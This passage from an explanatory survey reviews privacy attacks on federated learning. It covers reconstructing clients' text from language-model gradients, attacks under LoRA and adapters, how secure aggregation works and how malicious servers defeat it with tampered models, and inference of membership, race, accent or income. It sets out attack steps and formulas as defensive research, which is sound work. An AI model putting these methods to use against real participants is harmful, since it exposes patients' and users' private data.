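To find the order of the tokens, the attacker repeats the test one layer deeper. In models like GPT-2, the input to the second layer at each position depends on the token there and all the tokens before it. The attacker can therefore build a sentence from left to right, keeping only the continuations that pass. In one experiment with 32 sentences and 391 tokens, the first-layer test cut the possible opening tokens from about 50,000 to fewer than 300, and the second-layer test cut them to the correct 32.

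BERT, an older kind of language model, uses the words on both sides of each position, so the attacker can't check a sentence until it is complete. The number of combinations to try then becomes very large. On eight film-review sentences, DAGER's ROUGE-1 score was about 37 on BERT and 100 on GPT-2.

The hidden dimension explains most of the other results. On short sentences from a grammar dataset, Petrov and colleagues perfectly recovered batches of 64 sentences from GPT-2, but their score fell to 30 with batches of 128. On Llama 2 7B, which has a larger hidden dimension, the score was still 99.5 with batches of 128. Meerza and colleagues combine gradient matching with a similar test and also found that larger models leak more. With 64 sentences, their attack scored 69 on Llama 3.1 70B and 52 on the 8B version.

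Local training also protects text less than it protects images. In one test by Petrov and colleagues, the client trained on 16 sentences for ten epochs in batches of four, or 40 steps, and the attack still scored 95. Image attacks were much weaker after only a few steps. The text attack probably still works because small training steps barely change the embeddings, so the 40 gradients are sums of nearly the same vectors. Raising the learning rate fivefold lowered the score to 84.

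When texts are longer, a smaller batch is enough for the number of tokens to exceed the model's hidden dimension. *SOMP* (Li and Li, 2026) tests an attack on batches of 16 film reviews of up to 512 tokens each, using GPT-J-6B, whose hidden dimension is 4,096. The attack proposes many sentences, then selects the few whose gradients best add up to the observed gradient. It scored 76 on ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words two texts share in the same order, while DAGER scored 32.

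### How one client can read the others' sentences

All these attacks put the adversary at the server, where it sees one client's update or one batch at a time. Shrikanth and colleagues put it at an ordinary client that follows the protocol. Such a client can work out G, the average gradient of all c clients, from two successive global models and then remove its own share, as hospital A did in the first example. When all clients count equally, the formula is:

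average gradient of the others = (c × G − own gradient) / (c − 1)

The result is a mixture of everyone else's text. The number of tokens in it is usually far larger than the hidden dimension, so DAGER's test does not work. Shrikanth and colleagues instead separate the mixture one sentence at a time.

The attacker starts with the word list from the input embedding matrix. For each token on it, the attacker also estimates a "token direction", the sum of the error signals at every place where the token appeared, which carries information about the words that followed. This calculation requires a parallel-residual model, such as Pythia or GPT-J. A layer in a language model has an attention part, which mixes information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which handles each token separately. In most models the feed-forward part comes after attention, so its input already depends on the surrounding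 words. In parallel-residual models, both parts of the first layer receive the original embeddings, so the attacker can compute in advance what each token contributes to the feed-forward part and solve for the error signals.

The attacker next builds candidate sentences by extending partial sentences one token at a time and keeping the most promising ones. The gradient of the output embedding matrix helps identify these, because training on a sentence moves the row of each correct next word towards the model's internal state after the preceding words. For example, if the state after "the patient denies" closely matches the gradient row for "pain", then "pain" probably followed those words in somebody's data. The attacker also adds a small bonus for fluent English. The attack recovered nothing without the gradient comparison, and about half as many sentences without the fluency bonus.

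Most of the proposed sentences are wrong, so the attacker computes the gradient each would have produced and looks for it in the mixture. If a sentence was in the data, its gradient is present at some scale, and that scale should be the same for all its tokens. The attacker accepts a sentence if at least three of its tokens fit and give nearly the same scale. One of these tokens must be near the end, which rules out half-complete sentences.

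Finally, the attacker subtracts the confirmed sentences from the mixture:

remaining gradient = original gradient − Σ (scale × gradient of each confirmed sentence)

This makes the remaining sentences easier to detect, and the attacker repeats the whole procedure until a pass confirms nothing new.

The main demonstration used Pythia-160M, which has a hidden dimension of 768, and four other clients that each held 32 film-review sentences of 16 tokens. The total of 2,048 tokens was 2.7 times the hidden dimension. The first pass recovered 51 of the 128 sentences exactly, and seven more passes raised the total to 100, with no false sentences. The paper reports up to 80.2% exact recovery from mixtures with up to four times as many tokens as the hidden dimension. The attack also reproduced a street address, phone numbers and a message about a doctor's appointment from emails of the energy company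 Enron.

A smaller test, with 1,024 tokens, took between 11 and 19 minutes on one data-centre graphics card, so the attack takes little computing time for any organisation that can fine-tune such a model.

Shrikanth and colleagues also report that DAGER, FILM and SOMP recovered no sentence exactly in any of their settings, even with fewer tokens than the hidden dimension. Exact recovery overstates their attack's advantage over DAGER, which can't recover the last token of a sentence when the model is learning to predict the next word and so fails even if it gets everything else right. The researchers acknowledge this and report scores for partial overlap, on which their attack still did better in almost every setting.

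### Where the client's attack breaks down

The attack weakens as the number of sentences grows. With 512 sentences of eight tokens, it recovered 41% to 43% of them, and it hardly mattered whether they came from 64 clients or four. With 512 sentences of 16 tokens, a total token count more than ten times the hidden dimension, it recovered 42 sentences from film reviews, 48 from emails or 76 from medical papers, which is 8% to 15%. In still larger mixtures, recovery approached zero. The number of different tokens partly limits recovery, because the attacker can separate them all only if that number does not exceed the width of the feed-forward part.

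The attack is less precise on long sentences, despite the 100% precision claimed in the paper's abstract. With 32 emails, it recovered every sentence when Shrikanth and colleagues cut sentences off at 16 to 48 tokens. At 64 tokens, only 80% of the sentences it accepted were correct, and at 96 tokens only 67%. Three matching tokens are weaker evidence for a long sentence than for a short one, which may explain some of the errors. An attacker without the originals couldn't tell which sentences were wrong.

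The attack is also much less effective on models that aren't parallel-residual. Across all tests on GPT-2, a reduced version accepted 57 sentences, 38 of them correct, and it found none among 512 sentences. On Mistral-7B, it recovered 7 of 32 film-review sentences in the smallest setting.

Recovery did not change when clients were weighted by the size of their data, or across 20 combinations of learning rate and number of local steps. The second result is surprising because the paper describes an attack in which each client contributes a single raw gradient. The attack failed completely when the server used FedAdam, which rescales each entry of the averaged gradient before updating the model. In the first round, this leaves little more than the sign of each entry. Shrikanth and colleagues warn that an attacker who accounts for the rescaling might still succeed.

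### Fine-tuning only a small part of the model

The client's attack assumes that everyone fine-tunes all of the model's weights. Many federated systems avoid this because large models take a lot of computation to train and a lot of bandwidth to send. The most common alternative, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), freezes the original weights and trains two narrow matrices whose product is added to a large one. The length of their shorter side is called the rank, r. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and a rank of 16, the client sends 131,072 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

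LoRA reduces the leak because the attacker sees only r columns of gradient for each matrix. DAGER's test fails once the text has more than r tokens, however large the hidden dimension is. Petrov and colleagues still scored 94 to 95 on Llama 2 with a rank of 256, which they call standard for that model. Sami, Sen and Güler (2026) note in *MineGrad* that the rank typically lies between 1 and 64, which would limit DAGER to a sentence or two. The protection therefore depends heavily on a setting that engineers choose for cost and accuracy.

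Meerza and colleagues measured the reduction using four short sentences and Llama 2 7B. Their attack's score for recovering individual words was 97 on the full gradient, 56 under a federated version of LoRA and 41 under a method that inserts small trainable modules, called adapters, between the frozen layers. The score for pairs of adjacent words fell from 93 to 36 with LoRA and 30 with adapters, so the attacker got many of the right words but often in the wrong order. Meerza and colleagues assume the server sees each client's gradient separately.

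*Reconstructing Training Data from Adapter-based Federated Large Language Models* (Chen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) showed that adapters can also leak nearly all of the private text. An adapter compresses each embedding into fewer values, applies an activation and expands it again. Dividing the compression layer's weight gradients by its bias gradients gives sums of the original embeddings, much as division recovers the input of a fully connected layer. The attacker then tests the vocabulary against these sums and assembles sentences from the tokens that pass.

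Chen and colleagues' set-up favours the attacker. One adapter sits directly after the embedding layer, and in the main tests its narrow part is half as wide as the hidden dimension. That width limits how many tokens an attacker can identify, and narrower adapters leaked less. The method doesn't apply to LoRA, which has no activation after its narrow matrices.

A malicious server can get around LoRA's protection. In MineGrad, the server sends clients a sabotaged pre-trained model. It sets the LoRA matrices and the vectors that mark each token's position so that each gradient column contains almost exactly one token of the client's text. With a LoRA rank of 4, each layer exposes four tokens, and the server uses as many layers as it needs.

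| Study | Attacker | What clients train | Result | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Petrov and colleagues | Curious server | LoRA, rank 256 | 94 to 95 | No more tokens than the rank |
| Meerza and colleagues | Curious server | LoRA variant or adapters | 56 to 73 with LoRA, 41 to 50 with adapters, for four sentences | Little gradient information |
| Chen and colleagues | Curious server | Wide adapters | 100 for 128 sentences on Qwen2.5-7B | No more tokens than the adapter's width |
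| Sami and colleagues | Malicious server | LoRA, rank 4 | Near-perfect for single sentences; 42% to 52% of tokens for 64 | The sabotaged model doesn't learn properly |

The first three results are ROUGE-1 scores. The sabotage in MineGrad ruins the model's accuracy, so a client that watched its training error could notice. Sami and colleagues respond that training usually runs unattended and that one round is enough. A client would also catch the change if it got the original model from an independent source and compared the two, but Sami and colleagues note that users often download pre-trained models without any formal check.

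### Noise and clipping

Shrikanth and colleagues tested two simple defences on the 128 sentences. Adding random noise to the shared gradient reduced the number of sentences recovered exactly from 100 to zero at every noise level they tried. Clipping, which shrinks a gradient that exceeds a set length, had no effect. This makes sense because clipping multiplies the whole gradient by one number, and the attacker estimates the scale of each sentence anyway.

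Other attacks still worked after some noise was added. Meerza and colleagues added noise with a standard deviation of 0.00001 to a BERT gradient computed from four film-review sentences, and their attack's score fell only from 77 to 72. Clipping and noise together reduced it to 59. They didn't test stronger settings because the model's accuracy had already dropped substantially.

Chen and colleagues found that weak noise did nothing to prevent text recovery, and that noise strong enough to keep recovery below 2% made the model unusable. In their test, the server adds the noise after combining the clients' gradients. Noise added at that point would not protect clients from the server, which is the attacker their paper assumes.

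The results differ partly because the attacks define success differently. Shrikanth and colleagues accept a sentence only if its gradient fits the mixture almost perfectly, and a little noise can spoil that fit. Meerza and colleagues count every correct word. A defence that reduces exact recovery to zero may therefore still reveal names or diagnoses. None of these tests replaces a formal guarantee, which ties the amount of noise to the largest effect one person's data can have on what is shared.

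## Does hiding each client's update inside a sum stop the leak?

Most of the attacks so far start from the update of a single client. The server doesn't need that update, because it can train the global model from the average alone. Secure aggregation is a protocol that lets the server compute the sum of all the updates without seeing any individual one. Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues designed the best-known version at Google for phones and described it in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (2017).

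### Masks that cancel

Suppose again that there are three hospitals, A, B and C, and that their updates for one weight are 5, 7 and 3. Each pair secretly agrees on a random number, called a mask: 4 for A and B, −2 for A and C, and 6 for B and C. In each pair, the hospital that comes first in the alphabet adds the mask to its update, and the other subtracts it.

| Hospital | Update | Calculation | What the server receives |
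|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 5 + 4 + (−2) | 7 |
| B | 7 | 7 − 4 + 6 | 9 |
| C | 3 | 3 − (−2) − 6 | −1 |
| Total | 15 | | 15 |

Each mask is added once and subtracted once, so the total is correct even though all three numbers are wrong.

Masks this small would still let the server roughly estimate each update. The real protocol therefore counts like a clock, returning to zero at a fixed limit, and draws masks evenly from the whole range. With a limit of 100, the −1 becomes 99, and 7, 9 and 99 add up to 115, which wraps round to 15. Bonawitz and colleagues show that the masked numbers then look completely random, except that they have the right total.

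A model has millions of weights and needs a mask for each one. Instead of exchanging such long lists of masks, each pair of clients agrees on a short secret and expands it into the same list. They agree on the secret using a standard method (Diffie–Hellman) that works even when others read the messages. For 1,024 phones and an update of about a million values, each phone's traffic was 1.73 times its traffic without protection.

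### When a phone disappears

Suppose C loses its connection after agreeing on masks. The server holds masked updates of 7 and 9, which add up to 16, but A and B's actual updates add up to 12. The extra 4 comes from the masks that A and B share with C.

To prepare for this, each client splits its secret key into shares and gives one to every other client. Any t of the shares can rebuild the key, but fewer than t reveal nothing about it. When C disappears, the others send in their shares, and the server rebuilds C's key, works out the two leftover masks and subtracts them.

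But C may only have been slow. If its −1 arrives after the server has rebuilt the key, the server can remove the masks and find the 3. A malicious server could do this deliberately by claiming that C had dropped out. Each client therefore adds a second mask, known only to itself, and distributes shares of it. The other clients help the server remove C's pairwise masks if C is gone, or its personal mask if C is present, but never both. The server could still try to get both by telling some clients that C has left and others that C is present. Setting the threshold t above half of the clients and having them sign the list of survivors prevents this. With 500 phones, t is 251, so every total the server learns contains at least 251 updates. If the server might be working with up to a third of the clients, the threshold has to exceed two thirds.

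The server takes much longer when clients drop out. In a test with 500 clients and 100,000 values per client, it took 2 seconds when no clients dropped out, 62 seconds when 10% did and 143 seconds when 30% did.

### One message per phone

Google has deployed two generations of secure aggregation, but the need for phones to stay online through several rounds of messages has limited its use, according to *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* (Gascón and Raykova, 2026). *Willow* (Bell-Clark, Gascón and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which ten phones become available each second. Gathering 10,000 phones then takes more than 15 minutes, and the first ones may no longer be available by the end.

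In the Willow protocol, presented at a cryptography conference in 2025, a client sends one message and can then leave. Each hospital hides its update by adding a secret number. A sends 5 + 20 = 25, B sends 7 + 31 = 38 and C sends 3 + 44 = 47. Each also sends its secret number under homomorphic encryption, which allows the server to add encrypted numbers without decrypting them. The server adds up the hidden updates and gets 110. A small committee, which can be a group of phones or a separate organisation, decrypts only the total of the secret numbers, 95. Subtracting 95 from 110 gives 15, the sum of the three updates.

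In the real protocol, each client expands a short secret into a mask as long as its update. The sum of the secrets expands into the sum of the masks, so the committee's work doesn't depend on the size of the model. For updates of 100,000 values, a client uploads less than 500 KB and the server takes 407 milliseconds per client.

Clients must also trust a new party, the committee. If the server controlled most of it, the server could have a single client's secret decrypted. The version that protects against a malicious server also needs verifiers, who check that the server has counted each client no more than once. Their work grows with the number of clients. *WillowFold* (Hafezi, Abbaszadeh and colleagues, 2026) reduces it to checking one proof of under 60 KB, which takes less than a second for 8 million clients. The paper also closes a gap in Willow's security proof.

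Gascón and Raykova describe a single-message protocol of this type that Google runs inside isolated hardware for further protection. Google uses it to collect statistics about an Android safety service, not to train a model.

### Encrypting the whole update

Clients can also encrypt the entire update homomorphically. The server adds the encrypted updates and returns an encrypted total. If only the clients hold the key, the server can't read even the total, which masking would reveal. But if all the clients share one key, any client can expose everyone's updates by giving the key to the server.

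Splitting the key among a committee removes that weakness but has other drawbacks. Bell-Clark and colleagues point out that encrypted updates are larger than plain ones, and that the committee's traffic grows with the length of the update, which they consider impractical for their purposes. The system must also stop a malicious server from submitting one client's update for decryption instead of the total. Shi and colleagues count computing time and model size among the drawbacks of encryption. A few hospitals with good connections can probably handle these demands more easily than a million phones.

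### What the total gives away

Cryptographers call a secure aggregation protocol secure if nobody learns more from it than they could infer from the total. This definition does not limit how much the total itself reveals.

With only two hospitals, the sum reveals each one's update to the other. If A's update is 5 and B's is 7, the protocol gives 12, and each hospital can subtract its own update to get the other's, even though the cryptography works correctly. Bonawitz and colleagues prove that a colluding group that includes the server learns its own members' updates and the sum of everyone else's. With two hospitals, that sum is a single hospital's update. Homomorphic encryption has the same limit, because both hospitals need the decrypted result to continue training. Either method hides the hospitals' updates from an outside server but not from each other.

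Groups of organisations are usually small, with 5 to 10 members in a typical round, according to Zhao, Bagchi and colleagues (2024) in *The Federation Strikes Back*. If clients return single gradients, adding them is the same as computing one gradient on a larger batch. For example, if five hospitals each use 32 scans, the server receives the gradient of 160 scans. This makes image attacks harder, since they usually work less well as batches grow, but it did not stop the attack in which one client rebuilt other people's sentences from the average of their gradients.

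Taking part repeatedly creates another leak. If the total is 15 when all three hospitals take part and 12 when C is absent, C's update is 3, provided A and B sent the same updates both times. Lam and colleagues (2021) built an attack on this idea that uses records of how often each device participated to work out who took part in each round. Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese (2021), in *Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency*, note that the attack requires the server to send the same model in every round and the clients to train on the same data each time. Hospitals fit the attack better than phones because they join every round, but they might notice that their model had stopped improving.

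An attacker who only wants to know whether a record was in the data does not need the clients' complete updates. *Client-specific Property Inference against Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning* (2023) reports that separating a few numerical summaries of the updates answered this question more accurately than trying to separate the complete updates.

### Was this record in the sum?

The text attack on averaged gradients includes a membership test, because the attacker checks whether each guessed sentence contributed to the average. The attacker doesn't need any client's separate update to do this. Ngo and colleagues state the general conclusion in the title of a paper cited by the survey *Membership Inference Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (2024): "Secure Aggregation Is Not Private Against Membership Inference Attacks".

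The sum does hide which client supplied a record. *Industry-Scale Orchestrated Federated Learning for Drug Discovery* (2022) describes ten pharmaceutical companies training a model together. Secure aggregation kept their separate updates from the server, but a malicious company could still find out that some partner had used a particular training sample. It could not tell which partner, as long as all of them took part in every round. The project added legal controls and judged the remaining risk acceptable, which seems reasonable for companies guarding trade secrets. Hiding the source would help a patient much less, because membership alone can reveal a disease, whichever hospital supplied the record.

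The finished result can also leak information about who was in the dataset, because members tend to fit it slightly better than outsiders. *Privacy-preserving federated tensor decomposition of single-cell immune data* (2026) measures this leak in a joint analysis by several institutions by comparing how well donors inside and outside the dataset fit the released summary. Secure aggregation doesn't change that difference, but adding noise to the sum can reduce it.

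### How a server makes one record stand out

The masks hide each client's update, but the clients compute those updates on the model that the server sends. A malicious server can therefore choose a model that makes individual records easy to pick out of the sum.

The usual target is a fully connected layer. Each neuron multiplies every input value by a weight, sums the products, and adds a number called the bias. If the result is positive, the neuron activates and passes it on. Dividing a neuron's weight gradients by its bias gradient recovers an exact input only if a single image in the batch activates the neuron. If several do, the result is a blend of their inputs.

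Fowl and colleagues (2022) found a way to separate the blend. The server adds a layer in which every neuron measures the same thing, such as brightness, but with a different threshold. Suppose a batch has three images with brightness 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and three neurons have thresholds of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7. The last neuron responds only to the brightest image, the middle one to two images and the first to all three. The server can then subtract the gradients of neighbouring neurons:

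image between two thresholds = difference in weight gradients / difference in bias gradients

The difference between the middle and last neurons leaves the image with brightness 0.5, and the difference between the first and middle neurons leaves the image with brightness 0.2. Images that fall between the same two thresholds stay blended, so the layer needs more neurons than there are images. According to *ARES* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), about four times as many neurons as images works best.

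The division recovers only the layer's input, so Fowl's team placed the layer at the start of the network. Boenisch and colleagues (2023) used a fully connected layer already in the network instead of adding one, and set the weights of the earlier layers to pass the image through unchanged. This works only if all the pixel values are positive. Training programs usually rescale them so that about half are negative, and ReLU turns those into zero.

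Secure aggregation combines the images of all the clients in one total, which soon has too few neurons to separate them. An attack called LOKI (2024) gets around this by sending each client a slightly different model. Image networks contain many small filters, and in each client's copy only a few of them, such as three, let the image through, while the rest are zero. Each client's images then affect a different part of the total, where the server can read them separately.

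The server can also tamper with the training program. In *FedCVESA* (2026), it adds a term to the loss function of chosen clients, so that ordinary training gradually writes their private data into certain weights. The server then combines those weights separately so that averaging doesn't overwrite them.

### Silencing everyone but the target

Pasquini and colleagues found a simpler method that works with any number of clients. The server sends the real model to its target and a sabotaged copy to everybody else. It sets the weights and biases in the sabotaged copy so that no neuron activates, which makes the gradient zero for any data. If C is the target, A and B both return 0. The masks still cancel, so the total is 3, which is C's update.

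If clients return weights after several local steps, the silenced clients return the sabotaged weights unchanged. The server already has those weights, so it subtracts them from the sum.

This gives the server the update, but the server still has to recover the data from it. All the obstacles from the earlier sections apply here, including large batches and hundreds of local steps. However, the server can send the target a model altered so that the update leaks more.

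A subtler version leaves the other clients' training almost intact. The server alters the target's model so that a few weights, perhaps two among millions, have a non-zero gradient only if the batch contains a particular record or trait. It sends the other clients models in which only those weights have a zero gradient. The server can then tell from those entries in the total whether the target has that record or trait.

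### ARES: an attack that adds no layers

Gong and colleagues tried to design an attack that needs neither an added layer nor positive pixel values. The server fills the first layer with random weights, lets most later layers pass their input through, and sets thresholds in an existing fully connected layer. It then divides the gradients to get the intermediate values that single images produced inside the network. Finally, it must reconstruct each image from fewer known values than the image has pixels.

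It can do this because photographs compress well. A JPEG file stores a picture as a mixture of frequency patterns, few of which matter much. The attack uses the same kind of patterns and searches for the simplest mixture that would have produced the observed values. On photographs from ImageNet, Gong and colleagues report these PSNR scores, in decibels:

| Images in the batch | Boenisch and colleagues | Fowl and colleagues | ARES |
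|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 12.9 | 16.6 | 104.9 |
| 64 | 12.6 | 15.2 | 90.7 |
| 256 | 12.6 | 14.9 | 41.6 |

At 100 dB the typical pixel is wrong by one part in 100,000, so the result is effectively a copy. The comparison puts Fowl's attack at a disadvantage, though, because Gong and colleagues ran it in a layer deep inside the network, where ReLU had already set about half of the values to zero. The attack was designed to use a layer at the front.

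ARES and Fowl's method recovered about seven times the share of images that the method of Boenisch and colleagues did. With two fully connected layers of 1,024 neurons each, Gong and colleagues expect ARES to recover over 80% of a batch of 384 images. Their measured rates differed from such predictions by 3.5% on average.

Under secure aggregation with ten clients, ARES averaged 53.7 dB when the clients had 320 images in total and 51.9 dB when they had 640, about seven times LOKI's score. These averages could come from a mixture of perfect copies and failures, so they don't show how many images ARES recovered. The networks tested had only four layers, so it's unclear how well ARES would work on the much deeper ones that hospitals use.

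### Would anybody notice?

*Flamingo* (2023) describes a defence that adds almost no overhead, in which clients mix a fingerprint of the model they received into the secret from which they generate their masks. The masks cancel as before if every client has the same model, but if the server has sent different models, they don't cancel and the total is meaningless. The survey *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025) also recommends that clients check they all have the same model. Such a check would stop Pasquini's attacks and LOKI. It would also have stopped the ten-client test of ARES, in which Gong and colleagues copied LOKI's method of sending every client a different model.

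A server that sends the same altered model to everybody would pass the check, but large groups make this attack less effective. Suppose 500 phones each train on 20 photographs and the altered layer has 1,024 neurons. If the 10,000 photographs fall between the thresholds at random, each has about a 1 in 17,000 chance of being the only one between its two thresholds, so the server should expect to recover at most one. With four neurons for every photograph, the server could recover more, but in front of a network for 224 × 224 colour images that layer would have about 6 billion weights, which any phone could detect. For five hospitals with one batch each, a small layer would be enough.

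Group size protects clients only if the other members are real. A server that invents 499 phones knows their updates and can subtract them from the sum. Bonawitz and colleagues therefore require a public register of client identities for protection against a malicious server. Willow doesn't require one for ordinary clients, and Bell-Clark and colleagues acknowledge that this lets an attacker create fake clients.

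Altered weights are easy to spot too. Gong and colleagues change only the weights in their attack because, they argue, clients agree on the network's design in advance and would reject an added layer. But the attack fills the fully connected layer with identical rows, which a short program could detect if the client ran one. On a phone, the company that runs the server often writes the client software as well, so the phone's owner would be relying on the potential attacker to check for the attack.

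One could still reply that a reputable operator wouldn't risk sending out an altered model. For operators with a reputation to lose, Bell-Clark and colleagues offer a version of Willow that has less overhead but catches a cheating server only some of the time. Gong and colleagues answer that the attacker need not be the operator, because anyone who breaks into the server for a short time could send out the altered model. Concern for reputation is a good deterrent against a company attacking its clients as a matter of policy, but it does little to stop an intruder or a rogue employee. It also works only if clients keep records that could later prove what the server sent.

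### When the attacker is a client

*Extracting Private Training Data in Federated Learning from Clients* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack by a client, which none of these checks on the server would stop. The attacker picks a class of images and submits updates that make the global model worse at recognising it. When honest clients next train, their images of that class produce unusually large errors, so the gradients from those images are large and dominate the average. The attacker gets the average by comparing two global models and rebuilds the images by gradient matching. This worked with batches of 32 even when the attacker knew nothing about the other clients' data, while older attacks returned only noise.

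Wei and colleagues note that encrypting the updates defeats attacks from the server, which makes attacks by clients more important. Servers can try to filter out poisoned updates by comparing each client's update with the rest, but this attack got past four such filters. Under secure aggregation, a server could not run these filters because it never sees individual updates. Bonawitz and colleagues concede that their protocol does not check whether a client's contribution is sensible, and that a client who doubled its values would be hard to detect.

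## What can be learned about people without rebuilding their records?

Suppose five clinics train a model that predicts how patients respond to a cancer drug, and an insurer wants to know whether a Mr Berg is in the data. Everyone in the data has cancer, so the insurer needs only a reliable yes, and a blurred reconstruction of his record would be no use. A network that defeats every reconstruction attack may still leak that answer, because a yes or no contains much less information than a record.

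Membership inference finds out whether a record was in the training data. Attribute inference fills in a missing fact about a particular person, such as age or ethnicity. Property inference finds out something about a whole batch or dataset, such as whether it includes people wearing glasses. *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* (2025), a sceptical review, rates property inference as a minor risk because it doesn't single anybody out. The review makes an exception for federated learning when a client's data describe only one or a few people. A phone usually holds its owner's data, so a property of its dataset is often a fact about the owner.

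### How a gender classifier revealed race

Melis and colleagues had two participants train a network to tell men from women in photographs of faces. One participant tried to work out which of the other's batches showed Black people. Race had almost no correlation with gender in these photographs (−0.005), so the task itself gave the network no reason to encode it. The attack went like this:

1. The attacker collects other photographs and labels them by race.
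2. In each round, the attacker computes the gradient of the current global model on a batch of Black people's faces, and again on a batch without any.
3. After enough rounds, the attacker trains a simple classifier to tell the two kinds of gradient apart.
4. The attacker subtracts its own update from the change in the global model and runs the classifier on what remains.

Melis and colleagues scored the attack by AUC, the chance that the classifier ranks a random batch with the trait above a random batch without it. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect classifier scores 1. The attack scored 1.0 for Black faces, 0.93 for Asian faces and 1.0 for sunglasses. Training the classifier took less than a minute on average.

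The attack works because a network learns more than its task requires. When Melis and colleagues plotted the network's internal values, they found that the early layers grouped the faces by race and only the last layers grouped them by gender. The gradients of the early layers therefore depend on who is in the batch.

The same method revealed more sensitive facts from text. When a model learned to predict star ratings from reviews of doctors, the attack could identify each doctor's speciality almost perfectly from words such as "pregnancy" or "depression" in the embedding gradient. The attack could also detect a particular person's face and track when it appeared. An attacker who knows when a participant came back from a trip could link a new face to that trip.

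These tests were easy in several respects. There were only two participants, each update came from one batch, and in the race test, if a batch included the trait, every example in it had the trait. With twelve participants the AUC for faces fell to about 0.8, and it kept falling as more joined. Some reviewers were still identifiable by their vocabulary among 30 participants. Melis and colleagues also tried FedAvg with three and five participants. Each client took ten local steps, and 80% of one client's photographs showed the person the attack was trying to detect. The attack detected two people's faces and missed two others.

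The attacker also needs labelled examples of the trait. It is easy to find examples of people wearing glasses, but not of a particular stranger's face. Even a correct guess may not show which participant the data came from. Sending fewer gradients reduced the leakage only a little. When clients shared 10% of them, the AUC for guessing a text author's region fell from 0.93 to 0.84.

### Traits in voices and incomes

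Speech recognition suits federated learning because voice recordings reveal so much about people. Al-Ali, Ghavamipour and colleagues (2025), in *Personal Attribute Leakage in Federated Speech Models*, assumed a curious server that sees a model before and after a client trains it on one spoken sentence. The server trains copies of the model on public recordings of people whose traits are known. It then summarizes each block of weights in each copy by its mean, spread, minimum and maximum, which turns the 244 million weights of OpenAI's Whisper model into 1,916 numbers. Finally, it checks whether the client's numbers are closer to the average for one group or the other.

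The table gives the percentage of correct answers for three widely used speech models. Guessing would get 50%.

| Trait | Wav2Vec2 | HuBERT | Whisper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age (18–24 or 35–44) | 100 | 97 | 94 |
| Native or foreign accent | 100 | 80 | 93 |
| Dysarthria, a speech disorder | 59 | 76 | 81 |
| Calm or angry | 52 | 67 | 83 |
| Male or female | 64 | 63 | 46 |

Gender leaked least, even though it is one of the easiest things to hear in a voice. Al-Ali and colleagues think this is because the models had already trained on plenty of male and female speech. A model makes larger errors on an unfamiliar accent than on a familiar voice, so its update is larger and more distinctive. They tested this by training the global model on 137 recordings of ten accents before the attack. The attacker's accuracy in telling those accents apart fell from at least 90% to at most 20% for every accent.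 Speakers with accents outside the ten, such as Japanese or Polish, were still easy to identify.

The samples were small, with 70 speakers for age and 24 actors for emotion. In the tests of age, accent and gender, everyone read the same sentence. Real users say different things, which would probably make their updates harder to compare.

*Attribute Inference Attacks for Federated Regression Tasks* (Diana, Marfoq and colleagues, 2024) studies leakage from tables of personal data when the model predicts a number, such as income. The attacker knows every field in a person's record except one, here gender. The usual attack tries different values for the missing field and keeps those whose gradients best match the client's update. It was right 71% of the time when the model sorted records into classes, but only 50% of the time, the same as guessing, when the model predicted a number and the client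 had more than 256 records.

A second attack uses the model itself. The attacker fills in "male" and "female" in turn and keeps the value that brings the prediction closer to the person's real income. Diana and colleagues prove that, for a linear model,

share of correct answers ≥ 1 − 4E / w²

where E is the model's average squared error on the client's data and w is the weight it gives to gender. Suppose the model adds 10 (thousand dollars) to its prediction for men, so w is 10. The attacker can pick the wrong gender only if the model's error for that person is at least 5, which makes the squared error at least 25. If the average squared error is 5, at most one record in five can have an error that large, so at least 80% of the answers are right.

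An attacker does best with a model that fits the client's data very closely, such as one trained on that client alone. The client never sends such a model, but in linear regression a curious server can work it out. For example, suppose the model has one weight. When the global weight is 10, the client's training lowers it by 4, and when it is 6, the training lowers it by 2. The change shrinks by half a unit for each unit the starting point drops, so it would be zero at 2, which is the weight the client would reach on its own. The server needs more rounds for a model with more weights, and the answer is exact only if the client uses all its data in every step. In a test with four clients, Diana and colleagues found that an attacker with the client's own best model could be up to 30 percentage points more accurate than one with the global model.

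### Following one record through the rounds

The simplest membership test applies to places and words. Melis and colleagues trained a model on the New York places where users of the app FourSquare had checked in. An update shows which places occur in a batch, so the attacker checks whether they include every place in one person's profile. With 100 people per batch, 99% of the matches were correct. With 2,000 people, only 62% were correct because so many places appeared in each batch.

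Nasr, Shokri and Houmansadr (2018), in *Comprehensive Privacy Analysis of Deep Learning*, developed a test for whether a person's record was in the training data. Training reduces the model's error on each training record, and the gradient for that record shrinks with it. An attacker who has the person's record can compute its gradient on each successive global model. If it shrinks more than the gradients for records outside the training data, the person's record was probably used in training. Nasr and colleagues trained a neural network to make this judgement from all the observed rounds together, because the pattern over time contains information that a single model doesn't.

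An attacker can also get clearer evidence of whether another participant holds Mr Berg's record. It changes the model so that the error on that record goes up, and submits the result as its update. If another participant holds the record, that participant's training quickly brings the error back down; otherwise the error stays high. A malicious server can also isolate a client by sending back the client's own model instead of the average. The model then fits that client's data more and more closely, as it would if the client trained alone.

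Nasr and colleagues tested ordinary training and federated training with four participants. The table shows the percentage of correct answers when half of the tested records were members, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Data and network | Ordinary training, finished model | Federated, curious server | Federated, server isolates a client and raises the error | Federated, curious client |
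|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 photographs, AlexNet | 75.1 | 85.1 | 92.1 | 73.1 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs, DenseNet | 74.3 | 79.2 | 87.3 | 72.2 |
| Texas hospital discharge records | 68.3 | 66.4 | 71.7 | 62.4 |
| Shopping records | 73.4 | 72.4 | 82.5 | 65.8 |

Observing the training rounds helped the server with photographs but not with hospital or shopping records. Nasr and colleagues attribute the weaker results to averaging, which reduces each participant's influence on the model. The columns are only roughly comparable because the training sets differed in size.

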